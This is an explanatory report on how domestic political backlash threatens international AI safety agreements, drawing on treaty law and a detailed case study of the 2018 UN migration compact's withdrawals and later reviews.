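# Domestic political backlash and the durability of international AI safety agreements

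## What does it take for an international agreement to last, and how can it fail?

International agreements on AI safety are commitments between governments to limit, test or supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments have made few of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the existing initiatives and found that many rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. A stronger agreement would have to outlast the governments that made it, and a new government may have won office by promising to withdraw. Backlash here means organized domestic opposition that seeks to reverse an international commitment that has been proposed or is in force. How well an agreement withstands backlash depends partly on its legal form, what it demands, and what a state loses by leaving (its exit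 cost).

### The ladder of commitment

Lawyers distinguish treaties from nonbinding agreements, though the exact boundary is still under discussion. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A nonbinding agreement is a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no obligation under international law. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the latest draft definition from the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Under that draft, a clause declaring a text nonbinding is "normally sufficient" to make it so, but not always, because other provisions may contradict the clause. Governments can also disagree about an agreement's status, as when the United States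 regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding and Iran insisted that it was binding.

In political terms there are more steps than two.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | The leaders who issue it | Any of them, or a successor, at any time |
| Nonbinding compact | The government, usually without a vote in the legislature | Any later government, by announcement |
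| Executive agreement (United States) | The president, on authority from Congress, an earlier treaty or the Constitution | Usually the president, on the terms the agreement sets |
| Ratified treaty | In the US, the president and two-thirds of the senators present; in many other countries, parliament | The government, after any notice period; US presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote |
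| Treaty with its own organization | As for any ratified treaty | As for any ratified treaty, but the state also gives up its vote and its access |

Ratification is a state's formal acceptance of a treaty as binding. Commonwealth countries normally do not require their legislatures to approve treaties, though several inform them first. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days. Executive agreements are peculiar to US law. They bind the country internationally just as treaties do, but do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Without authorization from Congress or an earlier treaty, a president can make them only on a fairly narrow range of subjects, such as recognizing a foreign government or settling claims. The most formal international agreements also have staff, a budget and sometimes inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does through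 its organization in The Hague.

Governments increasingly use nonbinding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) covers more than three thousand nonbinding US agreements from roughly the past three decades, many of them obtained through freedom-of-information requests. This count is certainly too low, because the Defense Department alone identified six thousand relevant documents and had released only several hundred. Formal treaties became rarer over the same decades. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 a year, Barack Obama's sent about five a year, and Donald Trump's sent five in total in its first three and a half years. Executive agreements declined too, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Most of the officials and scholars surveyed for the paper in other countries also reported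 a growing use of nonbinding texts.

The United States uses nonbinding agreements largely for domestic reasons. A president can make one on almost any subject without asking Congress. When a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." For the same reason, Obama's negotiators insisted on the word "should" in the Paris climate agreement's emissions pledge, because "shall" would have made it binding.

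Nonbinding agreements are less credible than binding ones. Bradley and colleagues judge them easier to leave, because no law stands in the way and governments expect less damage to their reputation. A vote in a legislature also shows foreign partners how broad the support is at home, which a minister's word does not. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, adds that breaking a binding commitment can bring reciprocal penalties. Negotiators act on these differences. George W. Bush first proposed a nonbinding text for a 2003 arms reduction agreement, but Vladimir Putin held out for a binding one, partly to ensure that the United States was firmly committed.

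A more binding legal form does not always make an agreement last longer. William Howard Taft, as secretary of war, described an arrangement over jurisdiction at the two ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", yet it outlived Theodore Roosevelt's administration because later ones kept observing it. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) treats legal form as only one of the ways in which agreements vary. They also differ in whether anyone monitors compliance and in how much change they require, and some only confirm what states already do. A nonbinding agreement that requires little change can easily outlast a treaty that requires a great deal.

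### The rules on leaving

Under Article 42 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides. Ordinarily, under Article 54, it may use the treaty's exit clause, or leave at any time if every other party consents. An exit clause usually sets a notice period between the announcement of a withdrawal and the date it takes effect. Until that date, the state must still meet all its obligations under the treaty.

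If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, is narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. It must also notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. An election that brings the treaty's opponents to power would be very hard to fit into these conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a more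 likely candidate is a state outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have. That may not qualify either, because anyone drafting an AI treaty would have this danger in mind, and Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for leaving and ending treaties, but these rules constrain states less than they appear to. The United States signed the Convention and never ratified it, although it accepts much of the content as customary law. Legal rules also cannot physically stop a state from abandoning its commitments. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway. Under Article 55 of the Convention, a treaty does not normally end merely because its membership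 falls below the number it needed to enter into force. An AI treaty could therefore remain legally in force after losing a pivotal state, meaning one without which it cannot do its job. For frontier AI, the pivotal states are at least the United States and China.

Nonbinding agreements lack even this modest protection. The Convention applies only to agreements governed by international law, wording its drafters chose to exclude nonbinding ones. For now, a government can therefore retract its support at a press conference, with no compulsory notice period and without anyone's consent. About two-thirds of the formal nonbinding agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected contain a clause on termination or withdrawal, but ignoring such a clause breaks no law. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject has raised the possibility of extending the treaty rules to nonbinding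 agreements by analogy. In *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, fellow Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) was reluctant to pursue this, arguing that it would blur the distinction between binding and nonbinding agreements.

### Five ways to fail

Formal withdrawal gets the headlines, but it is one of several ways in which an agreement can come to nothing.

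- A government disowns the text before adoption, as several did with the 2018 migration compact after accepting its wording.
- A government signs and never ratifies: the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.
- A party formally leaves, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
- The parties let it expire. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran out in December 2009 with its successor still under negotiation.
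- A state stays in and ignores it: the Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention while running a large secret weapons program.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A long notice period for withdrawal does not stop a government from abandoning an agreement before adoption or from cheating on it. Inspections can expose cheating but cannot keep a government that openly opposes the agreement from leaving. The remedies can also undermine one another. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty, so making withdrawal harder may lead a government to violate the treaty secretly instead of leaving openly. That could well be worse for the other members, since an announced withdrawal at least gives them warning.

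### Objections to the content and objections to the commitment

Much of the opposition in the cases discussed later is called populism. Political scientists generally use the word for politics that sets a virtuous people against a self-serving elite. Populists can easily include international organizations in that elite, since the officials are remote and unelected. The sovereignty objection is the more specific claim that an agreement takes decisions away from a state's own voters and institutions. Populists often make this objection, but other people do too. In the early twentieth century, for example, US senators complained about presidents who concluded ambitious agreements without them, which was a dispute between two branches of an established elite.

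Objecting to an agreement because it limits national sovereignty is different from objecting to its terms, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power a company may use to train an AI model. One legislator thinks the cap is too low and will lead to job losses. Another thinks no foreign body should have a say over the country's companies, whatever the cap. Negotiators can satisfy the first by raising the cap. There may be no cap that satisfies the second, though an easier exit, a weaker outside body or a national veto might help. An objector who would accept the same rule as an ordinary domestic law is probably concerned about sovereignty. In practice, politicians mix the two objections, and a company that simply dislikes the cap has good reason to talk about sovereignty instead.

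Making an agreement nonbinding often fails to settle the sovereignty objection, even though the state keeps its full legal freedom. One reason is that nonbinding agreements tend to bypass the legislature. Oyarzábal warns that governments could use them to avoid the approval that treaties need in some countries. In 2019, a committee of the British House of Lords described a "scrutiny gap", since the duty to lay agreements before Parliament applies only to binding ones. Opponents who object that elected representatives were not consulted may therefore be right about the procedure, even when they are wrong about what the agreement says.

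### What an AI agreement would ask for

The lightest proposals would have governments report serious AI incidents to one another. More demanding ones would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits, including of their information security. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed apply such duties above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory, or nobody, could build models. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. All the demanding versions also need a way for each state to verify that the others comply.

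Thresholds of this kind would need regular revision, because developers need less computing power to reach a given capability as algorithms improve. One proposal would have the parties review the number at least once a year, and other researchers argue for revising it every couple of months. A state that signed would therefore be agreeing to a series of later decisions it cannot know in advance, which is close to what the sovereignty objection is about. States have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, which Finke attributes to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Finke expects that a similar belief about AI would make governments care less about preserving their sovereignty, but voters would not necessarily come to share that belief.

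Durability matters more for limits on training than for duties such as incident reporting. If a state stops reporting incidents for two years, its partners lose information, but it can resume reporting later with limited harm. If a state abandons a limit on training and later returns to it, it still has the models it trained in the meantime. A state also needs little time to do this. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months and that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four. One four-year presidential term outside the agreement would last nearly seven times as long as that lead. The remaining members can make the same calculation, and the fear of falling behind gives each of them a reason to follow the first state out, an effect known as contagion.

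## How did the migration compact lose states that had accepted its text?

The Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration is an agreement on how governments should cooperate over international migration. In July 2018 every member of the United Nations except the United States accepted its wording. By the end of that year sixteen of those states had voted against it or abstained, a few more had rejected it without voting, and the Belgian government had fallen. The compact created no legal duties, so its history is a good test of whether governments can avoid backlash by keeping an agreement weak.

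### From New York to Marrakech

The process began in September 2016, when all 193 UN members adopted the New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants and committed to negotiating a compact. Austria was among the supporters, and its foreign minister at the time, Sebastian Kurz, called migration "a global challenge and a shared responsibility" in a speech that month (Müller and Gebauer, *Austria and the Global Compact on Migration*, 2021).

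The United States left the talks in December 2017, before governments had begun to negotiate a draft. The Trump administration said that an international accord was "simply not compatible with U.S. sovereignty", according to the Migration Policy Institute's *A Once-Smooth Path for the Global Compact on Migration Becomes Rocky* (2018). The institute's *An Overheated Narrative Unanswered* reports that many people involved were privately relieved, since they expected the administration to obstruct the talks if it stayed.

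The other 192 members began negotiating in February 2018. UN News' *‘Historic moment’ for people on the move* (2018) reported that they agreed the final text in July. The 34-page text has 23 objectives. Some are administrative, such as collecting better data, making it cheaper for migrants to send money home and giving them proof of identity. Negotiators found it harder to agree on opening more legal routes for migrants and returning people who have no right to stay. The text reaffirms each state's right to set its own migration policy and to treat regular and irregular migrants differently. It contains no penalties or means of enforcement.

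Hungary rejected the compact within days. The Migration Policy Institute suggests this may have strengthened support at first, because few governments wanted to be associated with the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán. In July, Australia's government also came out against signing. No other government announced a refusal for the next three months.

| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Hungary pulls out |
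| 25 July | An Australian minister says the country will not sign |
| 31 October | Austria pulls out |
| 14 November | The Czech government rejects the compact |
| 20 November | Israel and Poland announce that they will not sign |
| 29 November | Slovakia's parliament votes against the compact |
| 4 December | The Dominican Republic declines to sign |
| 5 December | Bulgaria's government says it will not sign |
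| 6 December | Latvia's parliament votes against the compact |
| 9 December | Chile declines, a day before the adoption conference |

Switzerland, whose ambassador had helped to chair the negotiations, postponed its decision so that its parliament could debate the text. Italy did the same.

On 10 December, 164 governments adopted the compact by acclamation at a conference in Marrakech. The UN General Assembly endorsed it nine days later. UN News (2018) recorded 152 votes in favor and five against, from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States. Twelve states abstained and 24 did not vote. *Too little, too late* (2019), an interview published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, names the abstainers as Algeria, Australia, Austria, Bulgaria, Chile, Italy, Latvia, Libya, Liechtenstein, Romania, Singapore and Switzerland. Their reasons differed.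 Switzerland, for example, was still waiting for its parliament. Slovakia and the Dominican Republic, which had refused the compact, are not listed among the states that voted against or abstained.

### Five months with few defenders

The compact was adopted long after its text was agreed because Morocco wanted to host the adoption conference and needed time to prepare, including by putting up a building large enough for the delegations. According to the Migration Policy Institute, neither the other governments nor UN officials seem to have seen any danger in waiting.

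For most of that time the press ignored the subject. Conrad (2021), in *Post‐Truth Politics, Digital Media, and the Politicization of the Global Compact*, counted articles about the compact in thirteen German, Austrian and Swedish newspapers. They published 14 in July, none in August, 2 in September, 27 in October and 181 in November. None of the papers ran an opinion piece on the compact before October, three months after the negotiators finished. Conrad chose the three countries because the debate there was especially heated, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

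Far-right activists led the early online discussion of the compact in German. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, collected 267,865 German tweets about the compact from the second half of 2018. Its researcher Jakob Guhl told the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung that hardly anyone discussed the compact on social media until mid-September, when far-right and populist accounts took it up. His team found no visible rebuttals until November. It also found that far-right, populist and conspiracy channels had made 75 of the hundred most-watched YouTube videos on the subject, while established German-language media had made nine. These counts don't measure how many viewers the videos persuaded.

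The compact's European supporters had partly chosen to stay silent. The Migration Policy Institute's *Three Years On, Global Compact for Migration Negotiations Illustrate Europe's Ongoing Divisions*, which summarizes findings from Lena Kainz and Camille Le Coz's later interviews with European policymakers, describes their strategy as "keep it quiet and hope for the best". The strategy was understandable, since publicity for a technical text on migration might have attracted opponents. But when opponents emerged anyway, they could also accuse the government of hiding something. Conrad found this accusation of an official conspiracy of silence alongside the warnings about migration itself, and it was harder to rebut because there had been so little public debate.

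In Estonia, a well-known actor read the entire text on national television, which calmed the controversy, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Estonia's parliament also passed a declaration of support in late November, which may have helped.

The delay may not explain all the withdrawals. Kainz and Le Coz question the account that the compact lost support only in its final weeks. EU members had disagreed throughout the negotiations, and officials told researchers writing in The Conversation (2018) that there had been a risk of countries leaving from the beginning. Adopting the text in July would have given opponents less time to organize, but it would not have bound any state to stay, and Brazil later left the compact after adopting it.

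### What the opponents said

The most damaging claim was a false one, that the compact would create a human right to migrate. The South China Morning Post's *European Union criticises Austria for not signing global migration pact* reported that Austria's government gave this as a reason for refusing to sign, and that the UN denied it. Other claims were more extreme. *The Far Right targets the UN Migration Pact*, by Hope not Hate, a British group that monitors extremism, reports that a Canadian white nationalist called the compact "The National Suicide Pact". Guhl also found conspiracy theorists who attributed it to freemasons.

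Some complaints had a stronger basis. The compact does encourage governments to "educate" journalists about migration issues and terminology, though a Dutch member of the European Parliament exaggerated this into a threat to criminalize political criticism. The German Foreign Office had said that the interested public could follow the negotiations in New York, but documents that the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* later obtained indicated that diplomats had held some of the talks behind closed doors and that some states had wanted to make parts of the compact binding. Australia's government complained that the text did not separate legal from illegal migrants clearly enough, especially over welfare. Negotiators could have tried to address this objection to the compact's content while the draft was still open, but no participating government publicly opposed the agreement before the negotiations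 ended.

### How the campaign reached the Austrian government

Austria is the most important case because it had been so closely involved. It had volunteered to speak for the EU in the negotiations, and it held the EU's rotating presidency in the autumn of 2018. The European Commission said Austria had played an "extremely constructive and key role". Kurz, who had supported the process as foreign minister, was now chancellor. His conservative People's Party governed with the right-wing populist Freedom Party as its junior partner.

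Müller and Gebauer found that the Freedom Party's leaders took little interest in the compact during the negotiations because they saw it as a technical matter. In September Martin Sellner, a leader of the far-right youth movement Generation Identity, began a campaign called "Stop the Migration Pact". Hope not Hate reports that Sellner wanted to make populist parties "live up to the expectations of their voters". On 10 September Heinz-Christian Strache, the vice chancellor and Freedom Party leader, said in a tabloid newspaper that he was "absolutely critical" of the compact.

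Leading Freedom Party politicians then wrote 159 Facebook posts about the compact by the end of the year. Müller and Gebauer judged that 98 of them presented it as a threat and that 54 blamed an elite, such as the German government, the Social Democrats or the media. Sovereignty was a prominent theme, but the posts also raised crime, welfare costs and cultural identity. Because the party also objected to migration itself, no change to the compact's legal form could have satisfied it.

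In October Kurz announced that the government disagreed with 17 of the 23 points, although it had raised no substantial criticism of the text in July. Austria's official statement contained mistranslations, such as "planned migration" where the UN's German version had "regular migration". Far-right websites had been using the same wrong phrase. Strache's office reportedly sent draft passages to the foreign minister's staff, and the foreign ministry itself had little say. These details are better evidence of the campaign's influence than the volume of online traffic, because they connect the campaign's language to a government document.

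A November survey found that 49% of Austrians supported staying out and 29% disagreed. The pollsters asked after the government had decided, so the result shows that the decision was popular but not that public opinion forced it. German tweets on the compact increased eightfold after Austria's announcement, from which Guhl concludes that political decisions drove the online debate rather than the reverse. That is convincing for Germany, but in Austria the influence seems to have run both ways: activists got the attention of a party in office, the party moved its coalition partner, and the government's decision then gave the activists a far larger audience.

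German politics shows how much depended on who was in power. Campaigners there used the same language and much of the same material, and some members of Angela Merkel's party complained about the compact. But the far-right Alternative for Germany was in opposition, and on 29 November parliament backed the compact by 372 votes to 153.

Several governments pulled out within weeks of Austria. The Global Observatory's *Global Compact for Migration* (2018) describes them as following Austria's lead, and the Migration Policy Institute writes of a "cascade". Austria's example probably played some part, since it was a respected EU government with a central role in the talks, and its refusal made refusing look more normal than Hungary's had. But there were other causes. Poland's interior minister had already attacked the compact on 9 October, three weeks before Austria pulled out. The US government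 also lobbied against it, and formally approached other states through diplomatic channels in December. Some of these governments might have left even if Austria had stayed.

Slovakia's foreign minister, Miroslav Lajčák, was president of the General Assembly when states agreed on the text, and he celebrated the agreement as a historic moment. He resigned when the Slovak parliament rejected the compact four months later, but soon withdrew his resignation.

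### Other quarrels, and the fall of a government

Much of the argument was about the EU's handling of migration rather than the compact itself. Rone and Fielitz (2023), in *‘Stop the Pact’!*, describe how far-right parties and movements presented the decision on the compact as a referendum on the EU's supposedly liberal approach. EU members had failed to agree on how to share responsibility for refugees since the crisis of 2015, when very large numbers arrived, and the compact became another source of disagreement.

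Some governments also quarrelled internally. *The Winding Road to Marrakech*, Kainz and Le Coz's full report for the Migration Policy Institute, treats the compact as a proxy for disputes over who decides the EU's migration policy toward other countries. Member states questioned whether the EU's delegation at the UN had any mandate to speak for them. Some interior ministries came to believe diplomats had negotiated the text in a "UN bubble" without enough attention to border control and returns. Interior ministers who had felt excluded in the spring could reopen the matter in the autumn.

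In April 2018 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to call for a global agreement. By the time of the Marrakech conference, Euronews (2018) reported, a third of EU members did not want to endorse the compact. In the General Assembly vote, three EU members opposed it and five abstained. The Migration Policy Institute counts nine that did not support it, rather than eight, possibly because it includes Slovakia. Kainz and Le Coz argue that the split damaged the EU's credibility and limited its role in carrying out the compact.

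The worst crisis was in Belgium. All four parties in the coalition had accepted the compact, and the prime minister, Charles Michel, announced Belgium's support at the UN in September. The largest party, the Flemish nationalist N-VA, did badly in local elections in October and turned against the compact after Austria pulled out. Michel took the question to parliament, which voted 106 to 36 in favor on 5 December. He went to Marrakech on parliament's behalf because the government no longer had a common position. The N-VA left the coalition, and Michel carried on with a minority government that fell on 18 December, after little more than a week.

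Belgium voted for the compact the next day. The agreement had a comfortable majority in parliament throughout and outlasted the government that had accepted it. The government fell because one party feared losing voters to a rival further to the right. A compact on a subject that voters cared less about would have been much less useful in that contest. An AI agreement can likewise endanger a coalition even while most legislators support it, if one partner gains more from opposing it than from staying in office.

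### Did the nonbinding form protect the compact?

Supporters relied heavily on the point that the compact was not legally binding. Their opponents had an answer, and it deserves a fair hearing.

States can acquire legal obligations without signing a treaty. Customary international law develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers look for evidence of that belief in widely supported UN texts, among other sources, and a compact that 164 governments have adopted and review every four years might slowly become such evidence. Judges may also consult a nonbinding text when they interpret an unclear law. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a new customary rule does not bind a state that has objected persistently while the rule was forming. A government that dislikes a text therefore has a legal reason to reject it early and publicly, even if the text creates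 no obligations today.

The United States made this argument in December 2018, when it accused the compact's backers of wanting to use the text "as a long-term means of building customary international law". Kurz likewise said that Austria's refusal to sign would hinder the text from becoming customary law. Some advocates of migrants' rights had hoped it would gain roughly that status. United Nations University (2018) repeats a rumor that the US withdrawal began when Trump's adviser Stephen Miller came across a blog post by a liberal lawyer who argued that the compact could lead to legal obligations.

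Anne Peters, an international lawyer quoted by United Nations University, replies that the compact "cannot dictate any migration policy" because it describes itself as a "non-legally binding, cooperative framework". The disclaimer also weakens the argument from custom, because accepting a text on the stated condition that it creates no obligations is poor evidence that governments feel obliged. Where the compact mentions human rights that states have already accepted in treaties, those treaties bind them with or without the compact.

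The objection was therefore weak as a legal forecast, but it was stronger politically. Officials told the researchers writing in The Conversation that the compact, though not binding, should guide policy and set long-term ground rules. United Nations University points to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a nonbinding agreement between the Western and Soviet blocs. Dissidents in Eastern Europe came to cite its human rights clauses, a use the Soviet leadership can hardly have wanted when it signed. A government that does not want its critics to have such a text has a coherent reason to refuse, though that reason, stated honestly, is less alarming than the claim that foreigners will control the border.

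Governments worried about the compact's legal effects could have endorsed it and attached a declaration. The Netherlands did so, declaring that nobody could rely on the compact in an asylum claim, and Belgium attached an explanatory declaration. Refusing outright therefore suggests that a government also wanted voters to see it refuse.

The compact's nonbinding form gave it little protection from backlash and made matters worse in two ways. First, governments could withdraw their support with just an announcement. Second, saying that an agreement is nonbinding is a poor argument for joining it, because voters may reasonably ask what the text is for. Supporters spent the autumn explaining what the compact would not do and said much less about why they wanted it.

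A binding treaty would not necessarily have done better. United Nations University notes that even liberal EU governments wanted to avoid binding commitments on migration, and 192 states would almost certainly never have agreed to a treaty with the same contents. Because the compact was non-binding, broad agreement was possible, and governments that had left could easily return.

### Who came back

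Brazil left the compact and later rejoined it. Michel Temer's outgoing government supported the compact at Marrakech in December 2018. Jair Bolsonaro took office on 1 January 2019, and a week later the foreign minister told diplomats to inform the UN that Brazil was withdrawing. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president again in January 2023, and within weeks the foreign ministry announced that Brazil was rejoining. Brazil could resume its participation without negotiating.

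The United States has also changed its position with changes of government. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the compact's vision in 2021, and the second Trump administration has rejected it again, according to The Global Observatory's *Governing Migration beyond Washington* (2026). A change of government is not always enough to change a country's position, however. In Austria, after the coalition with the Freedom Party collapsed in 2019, Kurz's party formed a government with the Greens, who had vocally supported the compact, but the conservatives still refused to change Austria's position.

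States can restate their views on the compact at its review every four years. In 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the first review's declaration by consensus, and Bulgaria repeated that it did not regard the compact or its reviews as binding. The second International Migration Review Forum ended in New York on 8 May 2026 with another declaration. Agence Europe's *Faced with explosion in forced displacements, UN and European Union agree* reported that the EU's migration commissioner took part.

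The United States stayed away, and three days later the State Department announced that it would not support the declaration. *US rejects UN migration forum declaration, State Department says* (Shakil and Psaledakis 2026) reports that the department objected to UN efforts "to advocate and facilitate replacement immigration". *How Identitarian Rhetoric Is Reshaping U.S. Migration Diplomacy* (Rojas Venzor 2026) traces this vocabulary to far-right theories of a plot to replace native populations. The statement also said that the US goal was to "foster remigration", a term from the same circles for the mass removal of immigrants. In 2017 the administration had mainly defended its right to enforce its own laws. By 2026 it was attacking the purpose of cooperation, and rewording the compact is unlikely to answer that objection. Voice of America's *The United States Rejects Mass Migration* also quotes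 the government as saying that it has "persistently objected", which is close to the wording of the persistent objector doctrine in customary international law.

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the declaration by 147 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions. *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, the United Nations' record of that day's meetings, lists the opponents as the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. Italy had abstained in 2018. Hungary, the first state to reject the compact's finished text, did not vote against the declaration. The two votes concerned different documents, so the small drop from 152 votes in favour in 2018 is weak evidence of change, but the near doubling of abstentions suggests that support has become less firm. Italy's delegate, speaking also for Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, complained that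 the declaration did not reflect the differences between regular and irregular migration. This objection was to the declaration's content, and it left room for a later text that these governments could support.

### What the compact still does

The compact has kept operating despite losing members. The UN Network on Migration, which supports it, works through about 80 country and regional networks. Governments report on their progress and register pledges before each review. UN Geneva (2026) reported from the forum that states had opened more regular routes, improved search and rescue, and supported safer returns.

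Even states that withhold their votes take part. Lithuania abstained in May 2026, yet in Lithuania's mission to the UN's *Statement by the Representative of the Republic of Lithuania* (2026) it committed itself to working toward all 23 objectives. In March, 25 EU members made a joint statement on the coming review, although, as EEAS's *Statement on behalf of 25 EU Member States* (2026) acknowledges, not all of them participate in the compact. Austria, Italy, Poland and Slovakia were among the 25. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

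The compact can continue in this way because its objectives do not require every state to take part. Two countries can lower the cost of sending money between them whatever the United States does. An arrangement for reporting AI incidents might survive a departure for the same reason. But a limit on training frontier AI could not work without the pivotal states, even if 190 others stayed.

States have faced few consequences for leaving the compact. According to the Global Observatory's 2026 article, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Israel suffered no significant consequences for rejecting it, and a state as powerful as the United States suffers none at all. Rojas Venzor sees a less visible risk for the United States, which still needs other governments to take back the people it deports. Those governments may demand more in return if cooperating with Washington becomes unpopular with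 their own voters. So far the United States has been able to use pressure instead, which few of the other states that left could do. When Colombia's president refused deportation flights, the threat of a 25% tariff on Colombian goods was enough to reverse the decision.

It is harder to tell whether the compact achieves much for the states that stayed. Brookings' *The Global Compact on Migration* (2018) predicted that governments would mostly ignore it, because its 187 recommended actions were too many and required little beyond what states were already doing. Reporting is voluntary, so governments largely assess themselves. The UN's report for the 2026 forum counted more than 15,000 people who had died or disappeared on migration routes in two years, and at least 200,000 victims of trafficking over four years. Those totals cannot show whether the compact has failed or kept the numbers from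 being higher.

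## How does opposition at home become a withdrawal?

Domestic opposition has to get through several steps before it ends in withdrawal, and most of it stalls along the way. The agreement must attract public attention, a politician must tie it to a loss of sovereignty, and larger parties must fear losing votes over it. The government must then change its position, or lose office to one that will, and someone with the legal power to leave must use it. In Austria, a campaign against the migration compact changed the policy of a sitting government. In Brazil, an election brought in a president who withdrew from the compact. Belgium's coalition collapsed, but the country stayed in.

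### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, ministries and interest groups at the other, and needs a deal that both will accept. Putnam calls the range of deals that would get enough support at home a country's win-set. That support may be a vote in the legislature or informal acceptance, such as trade unions going along with an austerity program. Governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

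Authoritarian governments also have to negotiate international agreements at home. In 1930 Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty under the prevailing reading of the constitution. Parts of the Chinese state might reject an AI agreement, even though Chinese voters could not.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but prefers not to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the support it needs at home. In the 1960s, for example, US negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, and Congress refused to go along. Foreign governments may therefore distrust even a sincere leader who would face serious consequences for breaking a promise. A withdrawal after an election fits neither description well, because the leader who signed wanted to keep the promise and the successor does not. Putnam was mainly concerned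 with whether a deal would win approval. To last, an agreement also has to stay within each later government's win-set, the set of agreements that can get enough support at home.

Negotiators sometimes gain leverage by pointing out how few deals they could get ratified at home. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. This tactic can produce better terms, but it may leave the other side with a deal its own public barely tolerates, and a small shift in opinion there could undo the agreement.

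Domestic politics can also hold an agreement together. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. Germany and Japan acted first, which gave Jimmy Carter an obvious chance to back out, but he went ahead. Putnam attributes this to a powerful minority in each government that already wanted what the other countries were asking for. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant but privately favored the stimulus. An AI agreement would likewise be more likely to last if influential people in each capital wanted the limits for their own reasons.

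### Where opposition stalls

The same institution can provoke fierce opposition in one member state and hardly any in another. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, trace the difference to whether politicians have organized the public's discontent and whether opponents can use an election or referendum to force a decision. The table gives an example of each combination.

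| | No direct way to force a decision | An election or referendum can force one |
|---|---|---|
| Little organized opposition | The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Swiss membership of the UN |
| Strong organized opposition | Austrian membership of the EU | British membership of the EU |

Most international institutions belong in the top left box. The chemical weapons organization inspects industrial plants but rarely comes up in public debate, so intrusive inspections do not cause a backlash by themselves. An AI agreement would probably attract more attention, because far more people use AI than work with toxic chemicals.

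Once an issue has the public's attention, opinion can still go either way. De Vries and colleagues report a 2013 survey of more than twenty countries in which 68% of respondents agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution. But 48% said that international organizations take too much power from national governments, and only 37% thought their country should follow an international decision its government disagreed with. People with such mixed views tend to take their cue from politicians and the media. A poll showing that most voters want international rules on AI would therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to a campaign against a particular agreement.

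Such a campaign needs what political scientists call a political entrepreneur, a politician who takes up a neglected grievance to win votes, usually from a party that is losing on the established issues. Without one, discontent can last for decades with little effect. Many British voters had long disliked the EU, but membership was not a major dispute while no party in Parliament advocated leaving. Discontent and mobilization strengthen each other, so De Vries and colleagues do not try to establish which comes first.

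Voters tend to see trade, immigration and the loss of national control as one package, so political entrepreneurs can campaign on whichever part their supporters dislike most. Left-wing opponents of the EU usually talk about austerity and economic insecurity, and right-wing opponents about national identity.

Mainstream parties usually try to avoid the subject. In surveys of experts, Europe's mainstream parties scored around 6 on a 7-point scale of support for European integration. On average they favor it more than voters do, which gives challenger parties an opportunity. A mainstream party that turns against the EU to close this gap risks splitting its members and losing potential coalition partners. It can instead defend the EU, as Emmanuel Macron did in France, and some voters will reward it for that.

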